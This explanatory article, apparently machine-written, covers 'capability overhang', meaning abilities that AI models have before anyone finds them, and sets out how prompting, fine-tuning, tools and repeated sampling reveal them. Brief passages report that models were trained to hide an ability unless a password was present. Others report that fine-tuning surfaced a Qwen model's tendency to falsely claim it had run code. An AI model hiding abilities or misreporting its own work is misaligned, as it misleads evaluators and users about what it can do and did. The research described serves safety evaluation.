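# Capability overhang: abilities that AI models have before anyone finds them

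## What capability overhang means

In 2022, researchers gave PaLM, a large language model from Google, short puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. When the model had to answer straight away, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. The same model got nearly all the puzzles right when the researchers changed the prompt so that it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

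Nobody retrained PaLM between the two runs. Anyone who had stopped after the first would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do this kind of puzzle. A capability overhang is the gap between what a trained AI model could do if used as well as is feasible and what people have so far got it to do. An ability in this gap is latent, meaning that people can get the model to show it without changing the model or teaching it the task. Elicitation is any method of doing this, from a reworded question to elaborate software.

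The gap matters to people who have to judge whether a model is dangerous. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, describes how it draws out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation. The institute warns that testers who skip this step may badly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of a model. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

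### How a model is made and run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is called sampling. Because each draw involves chance, the same question asked twice can get two answers, one right and one wrong. This process may also explain why changing the prompt helped PaLM. When a model writes out steps, it can build each one on the steps before it, instead of having to do all its work in the one or two tokens of an immediate answer.

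The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as though the text were an exam paper. Post-training is all the training after that. It includes fine-tuning, usually on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of output more probable. When a task has a checkable answer, the score can come from a verifier, which is a program, proof checker or person that decides whether a proposed solution is correct. Verifiers are also useful after training, because someone who samples a thousand answers to one question needs a way to tell which is right.

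Most people use a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. Many authors, including the AI Security Institute, call this a scaffold. The institute's examples of elicitation include prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and keeping the best, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Most of these require extra computation. The inference budget is the amount someone spends on running a model on a task, in tokens, time or money.

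### The gap as a formula

Let $S(M, T, e, b)$ be the success rate of model $M$ on a set of tasks $T$, with elicitation method $e$ and inference budget $b$. Then

$$\text{overhang}(M,T) = \max_{(e,b)\ \text{feasible}} S(M,T,e,b) \;-\; \max_{(e,b)\ \text{tried so far}} S(M,T,e,b).$$

The word "feasible" matters because, with an unlimited budget and a good verifier, random typing would eventually produce a correct proof of any provable theorem, and every model would have an enormous overhang in mathematics. Capping $b$, for example at what a research group could afford, keeps the quantity informative about the model. Methods need a limit as well. A prompt that contains the answer, or fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions, may raise the score by teaching the task, in which case the ability was not latent. The line between bringing out an ability and teaching it is blurry, so two researchers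 who draw it in different places can report different overhangs for the same model without either being wrong.

The second term of the formula can in principle be looked up, but the first is unknown because it is a maximum over all feasible methods, including those nobody has thought of. Each time a model fails, that is evidence about one method at one budget. Failures with many methods make it more likely that the model lacks the ability, but they never test every feasible method.

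When researchers find a better method, the improvement in a model's score is a lower bound on the overhang that existed before the discovery. For PaLM, that bound was about fifty percentage points. It was also very nearly the whole overhang, since no score can exceed 100%, but this is unusual. More often, a new method raises a score from, say, 20% to 45%, and nobody can tell whether the model has reached its limit or a better method would raise the score further.

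Even the lower bound holds only if the improvement is real. A researcher who tries fifty prompts on a hundred questions and publishes the best score will report some gain through luck alone. The AI Security Institute asks its teams to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage, where test material gets into the data used to develop the method.

### Three ways the gap closes, and an event that resembles them

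Users can close the gap by changing any variable they control in the formula. They can find a better method $e$, as happened with PaLM. They can use a larger budget $b$ for search, for instance by drawing many answers and having a verifier pick out a correct one. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is called pass@k. They can also make a better choice of $T$ by trying the model on problems nobody had given it, where the best success rate on record is zero however able the model is.

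*The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) describes something close to the last of these. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book and gave it no clear instructions. The model used Blender, a 3D modelling program, to build an animated scene, added voices, music and sound effects, and returned a film 45 minutes later. Mollick had not known that it could operate Blender. This is good evidence of what one experienced user knew, but much weaker evidence of an overhang, because OpenAI or other users may have been well aware of the skill.

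From outside, all three look the same as a fourth event, the arrival of a more able model. An observer who sees that "AI" failed at a problem in spring and solved it in autumn cannot tell whether $e$, $b$ or $M$ changed, and often all of them did. For example, when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, OpenAI had already been selling access to its 2020 ancestor, GPT-3, for some time, so many new users were seeing abilities that already existed. But ChatGPT ran on a successor, GPT-3.5, with further training for conversation, and it had a website that anyone could type into. Some of what surprised people was old and some was new, and no one could tell which was which from the public reaction.

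Step-by-step prompting raises the same difficulty. In a note on *Chain-of-thought reasoning* (the technical name for the method), Andy Matuschak points out that the paper introducing it came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. In his view, people took that long to discover that a publicly released model was much more capable than they had thought, and he doubts that anyone can reliably evaluate a model's abilities before release. He refers readers to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023), whose eighth item is that brief interactions with these models are often misleading.

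Models were improving throughout those 19 months, though, and the method may have caught on when it did because models had only then become good enough to benefit from it. The date of a paper shows when people learned of a method, but not how long models had already had the ability.

A cleaner test is to try both the old and new models with both the old and new methods. If the old model succeeds with the new method, the ability was latent in it. If the old model fails with both methods and the new model succeeds with the old one, the ability probably came with the new model. This second result is less conclusive than the first, because the old model might have succeeded with some other method. Researchers cannot always run the test, because companies withdraw old models from service.

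### Where the term comes from

"Overhang" was first used in discussions of AI to describe computing hardware. In *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, it means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software for them. The worry was that many such systems could then appear soon after the first. If the software came before the hardware, early systems would be expensive and rare.

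The entry *Computing Overhang* on the wiki of LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, defines a related kind of overhang as a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example comes from a 2010 report by advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, solving a benchmark production-planning problem became about 43 million times faster. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. If the two factors are independent, the computers of 1988 could have solved the problem 43,000 times faster with the algorithms of 2003. This is quite close to a capability overhang, except that the undiscovered ability is a computer's rather than a trained model's.

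By 2020 the meaning of "overhang" had changed again. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020), written a couple of months after the GPT-3 paper, used the word for a world that has long been able to build transformative AI but hasn't done so because nobody realised it was possible. Jones put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, so they could easily afford a project a hundred times larger. The unused ability in his argument was the companies' ability to train bigger models.

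People used "overhang" in so many ways that the word became unreliable. In *Taboo compute overhang*, Stein-Perlman (2023) reports that his friends gave different answers when he asked what "hardware overhang" meant. He tentatively defined it as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but thought people would do better to avoid the term or define it every time.

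People began using "overhang" for abilities inside a trained model in about 2022, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did much to spread this use. Clark (2022) described the idea that August in *Thread by Jack Clark*, without using the word. He wrote that because nobody can easily predict what a larger model will be able to do, developers have to find its unwanted abilities after training and before release, a task he called "possibly intractable". Later that year he wrote in his newsletter about abilities that remain unknown because nobody has thought to test for them, and press coverage of ChatGPT introduced general readers to the phrase "capability overhang", though it is unclear who coined it.

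In March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4, Clark wrote that the model, "like GPT-3 before it, has a capability overhang" (quoted in Simon Willison's *4 items tagged “jackclark”*). He said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, so nobody knew the full extent of its possible misuse. Clark (2025) used the term again, putting "cyber capability overhang" in the headline of *Import AI 438*.

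### The adoption gap

In 2026 the phrase acquired a second popular meaning. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical person does with them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, uses it for the gap between what the tools can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Mollick similarly contrasts what the models can do with "what almost anyone is doing with them".

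This is a different quantity, the adoption gap. In terms of the formula, it is the difference between the best success rate anyone has reached and the rate ordinary users get. From here on, "capability overhang" means only the difference between the best feasible rate and the best rate anyone has reached. When one person finds a better method that nobody else knows, the capability overhang shrinks and the adoption gap widens by the same amount. The adoption gap then narrows as other people copy the method.

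Writers often treat capability overhang and the adoption gap as the same thing. The newsletter *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* describes a huge overhang of "undiscovered abilities", but defines it as the gap between what AI can already do and what most people do with it. Its example is a way of running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let users produce finished programs without human intervention. The users who discovered this technique closed part of a capability overhang, but an adoption gap remains because other programmers have not heard of it.

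OpenAI's evidence for the adoption gap comes from usage records. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many reasoning tokens (the tokens a model generates while working towards an answer) as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Even among companies' paying users who were active in a given month, 19% had never used the data-analysis feature and 14% had never used reasoning. These figures show how unevenly people use the product, but they don't include a success rate. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the comparison is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the true ceiling of the tools. Someone who uses seven times as many tokens may be getting much more out of the model, or may have harder problems. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats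 heavy use of reasoning as if it were productivity, and that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary of more use.

The upper end of the adoption gap can also be uncertain. Romero (2026), in *Anthropic’s New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot*, discusses a chart in which language models could in theory at least double the speed of 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while Anthropic's own usage data covered 33%. Anthropic expected use to grow and close the gap. Alberto Romero, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the gap may just as well show what the models cannot do in real work. The chart is compatible with either explanation. The 94% is an estimate of what should be possible, not the best result anyone has reached, and the 33% leaves out the use of other companies' products. To find out who is right, someone would have to try to get a model to do the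 tasks that the usage data did not cover.

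## How prompts, fine-tuning and tools bring out abilities a model already has

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. One user may still get far better work out of the same model than another, because they give it different text and run different software around it.

### Why the wording of a prompt matters

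The text that a base model learns to predict contains both careful solutions and careless guesses. A maths question laid out like a textbook exercise usually comes before a worked solution. The same question in a chat thread may come before a guess or a joke. What the model writes depends on which kind of text the prompt resembles. In a simplified picture, where $k$ runs over the kinds of text that could follow,

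$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{correct} \mid k, \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it writes a worked solution and 5% of the time when it guesses. Changing the prompt so that the model writes a worked solution 90% of the time instead of 10% raises its overall accuracy from 10.5% to 54.5%, even though it has become no better at solving or guessing.

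This picture is simplified, because real models don't keep a list of kinds of text, and post-training makes the helpful kinds much more likely whatever the prompt. But it explains how a few words can matter so much. Researchers can also produce this effect on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

### Step-by-step prompting

The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, the method PaLM used to solve the puzzles about liars. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put a few solved examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, the largest PaLM model solved about 18% of the problems when the examples gave only the answers and about 57% when they showed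 the steps.

Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". The accuracy of an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier arithmetic test called MultiArith. This result is the stronger evidence of a latent ability, because the prompt contained no worked examples from which the model could have learned arithmetic.

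Besides selecting the right kind of text, the sentence gave the model more computation per question by getting it to write out steps, so both the method $e$ and the budget $b$ changed. The benefit also depended on model size. Wei and colleagues saw little or no benefit in small models, and gains only at around 100 billion parameters.

AI companies then used reinforcement learning to reward models for reasoning at length before they answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning has since become less helpful. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on 100 GSM8K problems and found that the request raised GPT-4o mini's score from 86% to 91% and GPT-4o's from 88% to 93%. The gain is smaller partly because a model that starts at 88% can improve by at most 12 points. Models also now elaborate without being asked. In the tests reported in *Brevity Constraints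 Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), large models typically wrote about 200 tokens in reply to a bare question.

### Prompts that backfire

Khan was mainly interested in a stricter prompt, which told the model it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge. One test problem shows why this might help. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She invites 16 people and the bags are $2 each, so she spends $24. With the ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18, but with the strict prompt it took the wording literally and answered correctly.

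GPT-4o scored 97% on the 100 problems with the strict prompt and 93% with the ordinary one. GPT-5 did better with the ordinary prompt, scoring 96.36% across 1,317 problems, compared with 94.00% with the strict one. According to Khan, the rules that stopped the weaker model from reading too much into a problem made the stronger one read it too literally.

The evidence that the strict prompt hurt GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that it helped GPT-4o. GPT-5 solved about 31 fewer problems with the strict prompt, which is unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o solved four problems only with the strict prompt and none only with the other prompt, but two equally good prompts would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. It is also somewhat unclear which model Khan tested, because the version name listed for GPT-5 includes a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

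Hakim reports a larger effect from shortening answers. Hakim found 115 problems, out of 1,485 from five benchmarks, on which small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better than large ones. Seven models then tried those problems again with instructions to be brief, such as using fewer than 50 words on a maths problem. The large models' scores rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' scores fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim takes this as proof that the large models already had the ability but that over-long answers kept them from showing it.

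I would expect a good part of this pattern from almost any new prompt.

The experiment covered only problems that Hakim picked because large models did badly on them and small models did well. Some of the large models' failures will have been near misses that any change of wording could have turned into correct answers, and some of the small models' successes will have been luck. Testing the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems would show whether brevity helps large models in general.

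Despite these weaknesses, the two studies give testers reason to be careful. In the overhang formula, the best method $e$ depends on the model $M$, so a tester who reuses last year's best prompt on this year's model may underestimate what the new model can do.

### From worked examples to fine-tuning

Prompts and fine-tuning look like very different things, but both add information to a model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, for someone who already has a model with weights $\theta$, as

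$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. Everything specific to the task counts towards the program's length, whether it is a prompt, a set of training examples or a file of altered parameters. The length in bits is what someone has to add to the model to reach the score.

The usual methods can be ordered by the length of the program they require. The shortest useful programs contain a prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and bring modest gains. Longer programs fine-tune the model on a small set of examples and bring larger gains. The longest programs store new parameters directly.

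A very small program can greatly improve a model's score. The base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of roughly 150 kilobytes, about the size of an image file, and much larger programs added little.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran their methods on a smaller, untrained Olmo model with random weights. Their best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the same model after pre-training, the stage that produces a base model. Nearly all of the ability therefore came from the pre-trained model, not from what the researchers added. Post-training then made that ability far easier to reach. With post-trained models, using programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. However, the post-training included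 GSM8K's training problems, which may account for some of the effect.

The measure does not count the work of finding the program. A short prompt may take a long search to find, so an ability that takes few bits to bring out can stay hidden for a long time.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) approaches the same question by limiting how many parameters fine-tuning may change. The researchers picked parameters at random, trained only those, and compared the result with fine-tuning the whole model. If $S_0$ is the score before training, $S_n$ the score after training $n$ parameters and $S_{\text{full}}$ the score after training all of them, the share of the gap recovered is

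$$\frac{S_n - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}.$$

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a model's score before training and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For a model that scores 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 50%. The pattern held across several kinds of task, model sizes and model families. The parameters were chosen at random, which strengthens the evidence that the ability was already there, because a careful choice would have carried information about the task. But the 50% is a best case, and some of the gap may not have been latent ability, since full fine-tuning may teach a model new things.

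In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters. Changing any one of these numbers shifts many of the model's weights at once, in a pattern the researchers fixed beforehand. Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

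The size of this gain is uncertain. A table in the same paper, with baselines from earlier work, lists the model's score before this training as 88.2%. If that is right, training the 13 numbers added less than four points. The table gives 76.0% for a smaller Qwen model. The results on harder tests are more convincing. The average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

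Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They also note that tiny updates worked much better on Qwen than on Meta's Llama models, possibly because Qwen's training data contained similar problems. All their tests were in mathematics.

### How little training counts as revealing

One way to rule out that fine-tuning taught a model an ability is to give the model no answers during training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned base models on labels the models produced themselves. The models judged, for example, whether a claim is true, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, or which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

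Their method gives random labels to a handful of examples, typically eight, and then adds or revises labels one at a time. It rates a labelled set $D$ by the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D),$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$ and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as it can when all the labels follow a single concept that it knows. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true. Without that term the method could label everything true, which is perfectly predictable and useless. The search keeps a new label if it raises the score and usually drops it otherwise.

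With Llama 3 models, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones for truthfulness and maths. For helpfulness, it worked better than training on labels from human annotators. When the same base models were asked the questions directly, with a carefully tuned prompt, they often did no better than guessing. In another test, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 80% of the time, the same as after training on correct labels, while five human annotators were right about 60% of the time.

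Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. A large language model can surely spot the word "sun", but nothing indicated that this was the researchers' rule. Failure with this method is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, while success is strong evidence that the ability was already present, at least for judging answers, which can be easier than producing them.

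Most fine-tuning does supply answers, so it matters how much information they contain. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why a single example can be enough to bring out an ability. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", for "a simple addition problem" or for "2 × 2". A model may already be able to give all three, so that training only has to show which one the user wants. If $m$ readings are equally likely and one example fits only one of them, that example removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty.

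They propose to measure what a model takes from $n$ training examples by its excess description length,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell_i - L_{\text{final}} \right).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's surprise, in bits, at the $i$th answer just before it trains on that answer, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is its average surprise at new answers after training. If a model starts at 1 bit per answer and ends at 0.1, the total is 0.9 bits when a single example causes the whole drop, and about 450 bits when the surprise falls evenly over a thousand examples. The final scores are the same, but the low total suggests that the model already had the ability, while the high total suggests that training taught it.

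*Bits That Count* reports experiments with this measure on several model families. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. However, if a model can already produce the right answers but writes them in a format the grader rejects, its score will rise very quickly once it learns the accepted format, and that can look like a gain in ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

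Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for a principled cutoff between small and large additions to a model and concluded that there doesn't seem to be one. The extreme cases are still clear enough. A few hundred bytes cannot hold both English and arithmetic, so if an addition that small produces a large gain, the gain must come mostly from what the model had already learned. A gain that needs several gigabytes is little evidence of what the model could do before, because that much data can hold a great deal.

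For cases in between, a comparison may work better than a cutoff. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for tendencies (what a model does in some circumstances) rather than abilities. An earlier search had found prompts that made a Qwen model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters that full training would have changed. The model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. The difference disappeared when they trained too few parameters or all of them. To test abilities in a similar way, researchers could check whether a model needs much less training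 to pick up one skill than it needs for other skills of similar difficulty, or than other models of similar size need for the same skill.

### Tools and memory

Unlike prompting and fine-tuning, tools give a model outside help. In program-aided prompting, which Khan describes, the model writes a short program for a word problem and an ordinary interpreter runs it. A model that sets up problems correctly but makes multiplication mistakes then gets the right answer. Memory helps in a similar way. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but a harness that saves notes and brings them back lets it continue work that would not otherwise fit.

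This makes tools the strongest of the methods, but also the one where it is hardest to tell which abilities the model already had. A model that solves a problem with a code interpreter already had the ability to turn the problem into code, but the interpreter does the arithmetic. A model with a search engine may have found the answer online.

### Two cases from mathematics

In late 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, began giving unsolved maths problems to GPT-5.2, then one of the newest models (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). Barreto is an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. They took the problems from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected more than 1,200 questions posed by Paul Erdős.

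They soon noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to write prompts that Barreto describes as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". The prediction account gives a plausible reason why this would work. In books and papers, the words "this problem is open" are usually followed by a survey of partial results, and an exercise by a solution.

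Price also developed a routine of asking a chatbot for a solution, giving that solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeating this until he had one that looked workable. A harness automates these steps. A fresh copy may check the proof better because its prompt does not contain the earlier conversation, in which the model had presented the proof as correct.

On Christmas morning Barreto posted their first apparent success, a proof for problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Barreto checked the proof's logic with Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution.

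In the other case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 together with a proof, found by the model, of the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. It holds that one can choose loops in a graph so that every edge lies on exactly two of them, unless a single edge is the only link between two parts of the graph. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, because every edge borders two faces.

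OpenAI also published the prompt, which Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes. The prompt told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents running in parallel, not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it "before even thinking of returning or giving up". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort the problem needed. The proof was short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried.

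The evidence does not support the magazine's claim that all it took was telling the AI not to give up. The model was new, and 64 agents working for eight hours would amount to 512 agent-hours, far more than an ordinary question gets. The instruction may have helped mainly by making the model use that time. Barreto and Price likewise combined their wording with a new model, repeated checking and a choice among many problems.

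Neither article reports running the same model on the same problem without the special wording, so we don't know how much the wording contributed to the success. A fair comparison would keep the model, tools and budget the same and change only the wording. It would also need many runs, since a single success or failure could be luck. If the wording raised the chance of a proof from 10% to 30%, a researcher would need roughly 60 runs with it and 60 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The model would also have to run without internet access, because both proofs are now online.

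## How repeated sampling and search turn rare successes into reliable ones

A long run like the one behind the cycle double cover proof helps in large part by giving the model extra attempts. Because sampling involves chance, a model that fails at a problem may solve it on the next try. Someone who pays for a thousand tries can get a solution that someone who asks once would almost never see.

### The arithmetic of trying again

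Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$ and that no attempt affects the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.5\%$, a hundred attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success, since $1-0.995^{100}\approx 0.39$. The chance reaches 50% at 139 attempts and 99% at a thousand.

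OpenAI's early programming model Codex had a success rate this low on one of the 164 hand-written exercises in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The exercise gave the model a function that scrambles a text by rotating its letters in groups of three, and asked for a function to unscramble it. The largest Codex model wrote a working function about once in 200 attempts.

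Nobody can observe $p$ directly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen and colleagues drew $n=200$ attempts at each exercise, counted the $c$ attempts that passed the tests, and computed

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts, taken from the $n$, that contain no correct attempt. The score for the whole set is the average result over all the exercises.

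Putting $c/n$ into the first formula in place of $p$ gives too low a figure on average. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ grows, so overestimating $p$ raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For an exercise with $p=0.5\%$, 200 attempts and $k=100$, the estimate would average about 33%, while the true value is 39%.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct. Coverage is pass@k averaged over the problems.

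Coverage kept rising with more attempts on all five sets of problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time resolved 43% with one attempt. Several attempts with a cheaper model could also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and resolved 29.6% of issues, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and resolved 24%.

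Most of the curves roughly followed the formula $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$, where $c$ is coverage after $k$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to each model and task. Both numbers are negative when coverage rises with $k$, so the formula predicts that coverage will eventually approach 100%. The evidence doesn't support that prediction, because some curves for formal proofs fitted the formula poorly, and eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

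If $p$ is zero, pass@k is zero for every $k$, but sampling can never establish that $p$ is exactly zero. Ten thousand failures only make it unlikely that $p$ is above about 0.03%. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "zero" means too small to detect with a feasible number of samples, and a tester who can draw more samples may set a lower threshold.

The formula also overestimates success when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time on half the problems in a set and never on the other half, because it misreads a term in those questions. Its average success rate is 0.5%, as in the example above. But 100 attempts at each problem will solve about 32% of them, not the 39% given by the formula, and 1,000 attempts will solve 50%, not 99%. After that, more attempts with the same prompt won't solve any more problems.

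In real results, success rates can vary even more from problem to problem. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. The average success rate on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what repeated sampling can achieve, and researchers have to estimate $p$ for each problem.

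Making the attempts more varied can help. The simplest way is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Another way is to use several models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a way to choose how many attempts to take from each model that accounts for how often different models fail together.

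### Finding an answer and recognising it

Coverage measures success as if someone could always pick out a correct attempt when there is one. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem without the answer key, using majority voting and a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range of attempts, their largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

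Voting picks the most common answer, so it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If the correct answer turns up in one of 200 attempts and a particular wrong answer turns up in 50, the wrong answer wins, and making more attempts at the same rates doesn't help.

Some of the coverage may also be due to luck, since a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. Brown and colleagues read 105 such solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and found that over 90% used valid reasoning. This is weaker evidence about Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose coverage on the harder MATH test rose from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 attempts. Lucky guesses probably account for much of that rise, because many of the answers are small whole numbers. The answer key can also be wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and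 the listed answer to that one was incorrect.

Repeated sampling still produces right answers that verifiers fail to identify. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a single attempt was right 24% of the time on 441 hard problems. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the share of problems on which a trained verifier led to the right answer rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

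### What a larger budget buys

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra computation improves the accuracy of Gemini Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system that explores several ideas in parallel. On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, accuracy rose substantially as they increased the computation by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. Accuracy on PhD-level exercises followed a similar pattern but was much lower. They concluded that more computation would not be enough for research mathematics and turned to improving the harness.

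Feng and colleagues also found that the January 2026 version matched the July 2025 version on the olympiad problems with about a hundredth of the computation. So when a new model solves something in an ordinary run, its predecessor may have been able to do the same with a hundred times the computation. The newer version also solved a 2025 olympiad problem that the older one had failed. This is limited evidence of a new ability, because the problem had been public for six months by then and they don't claim that the model had never seen it.

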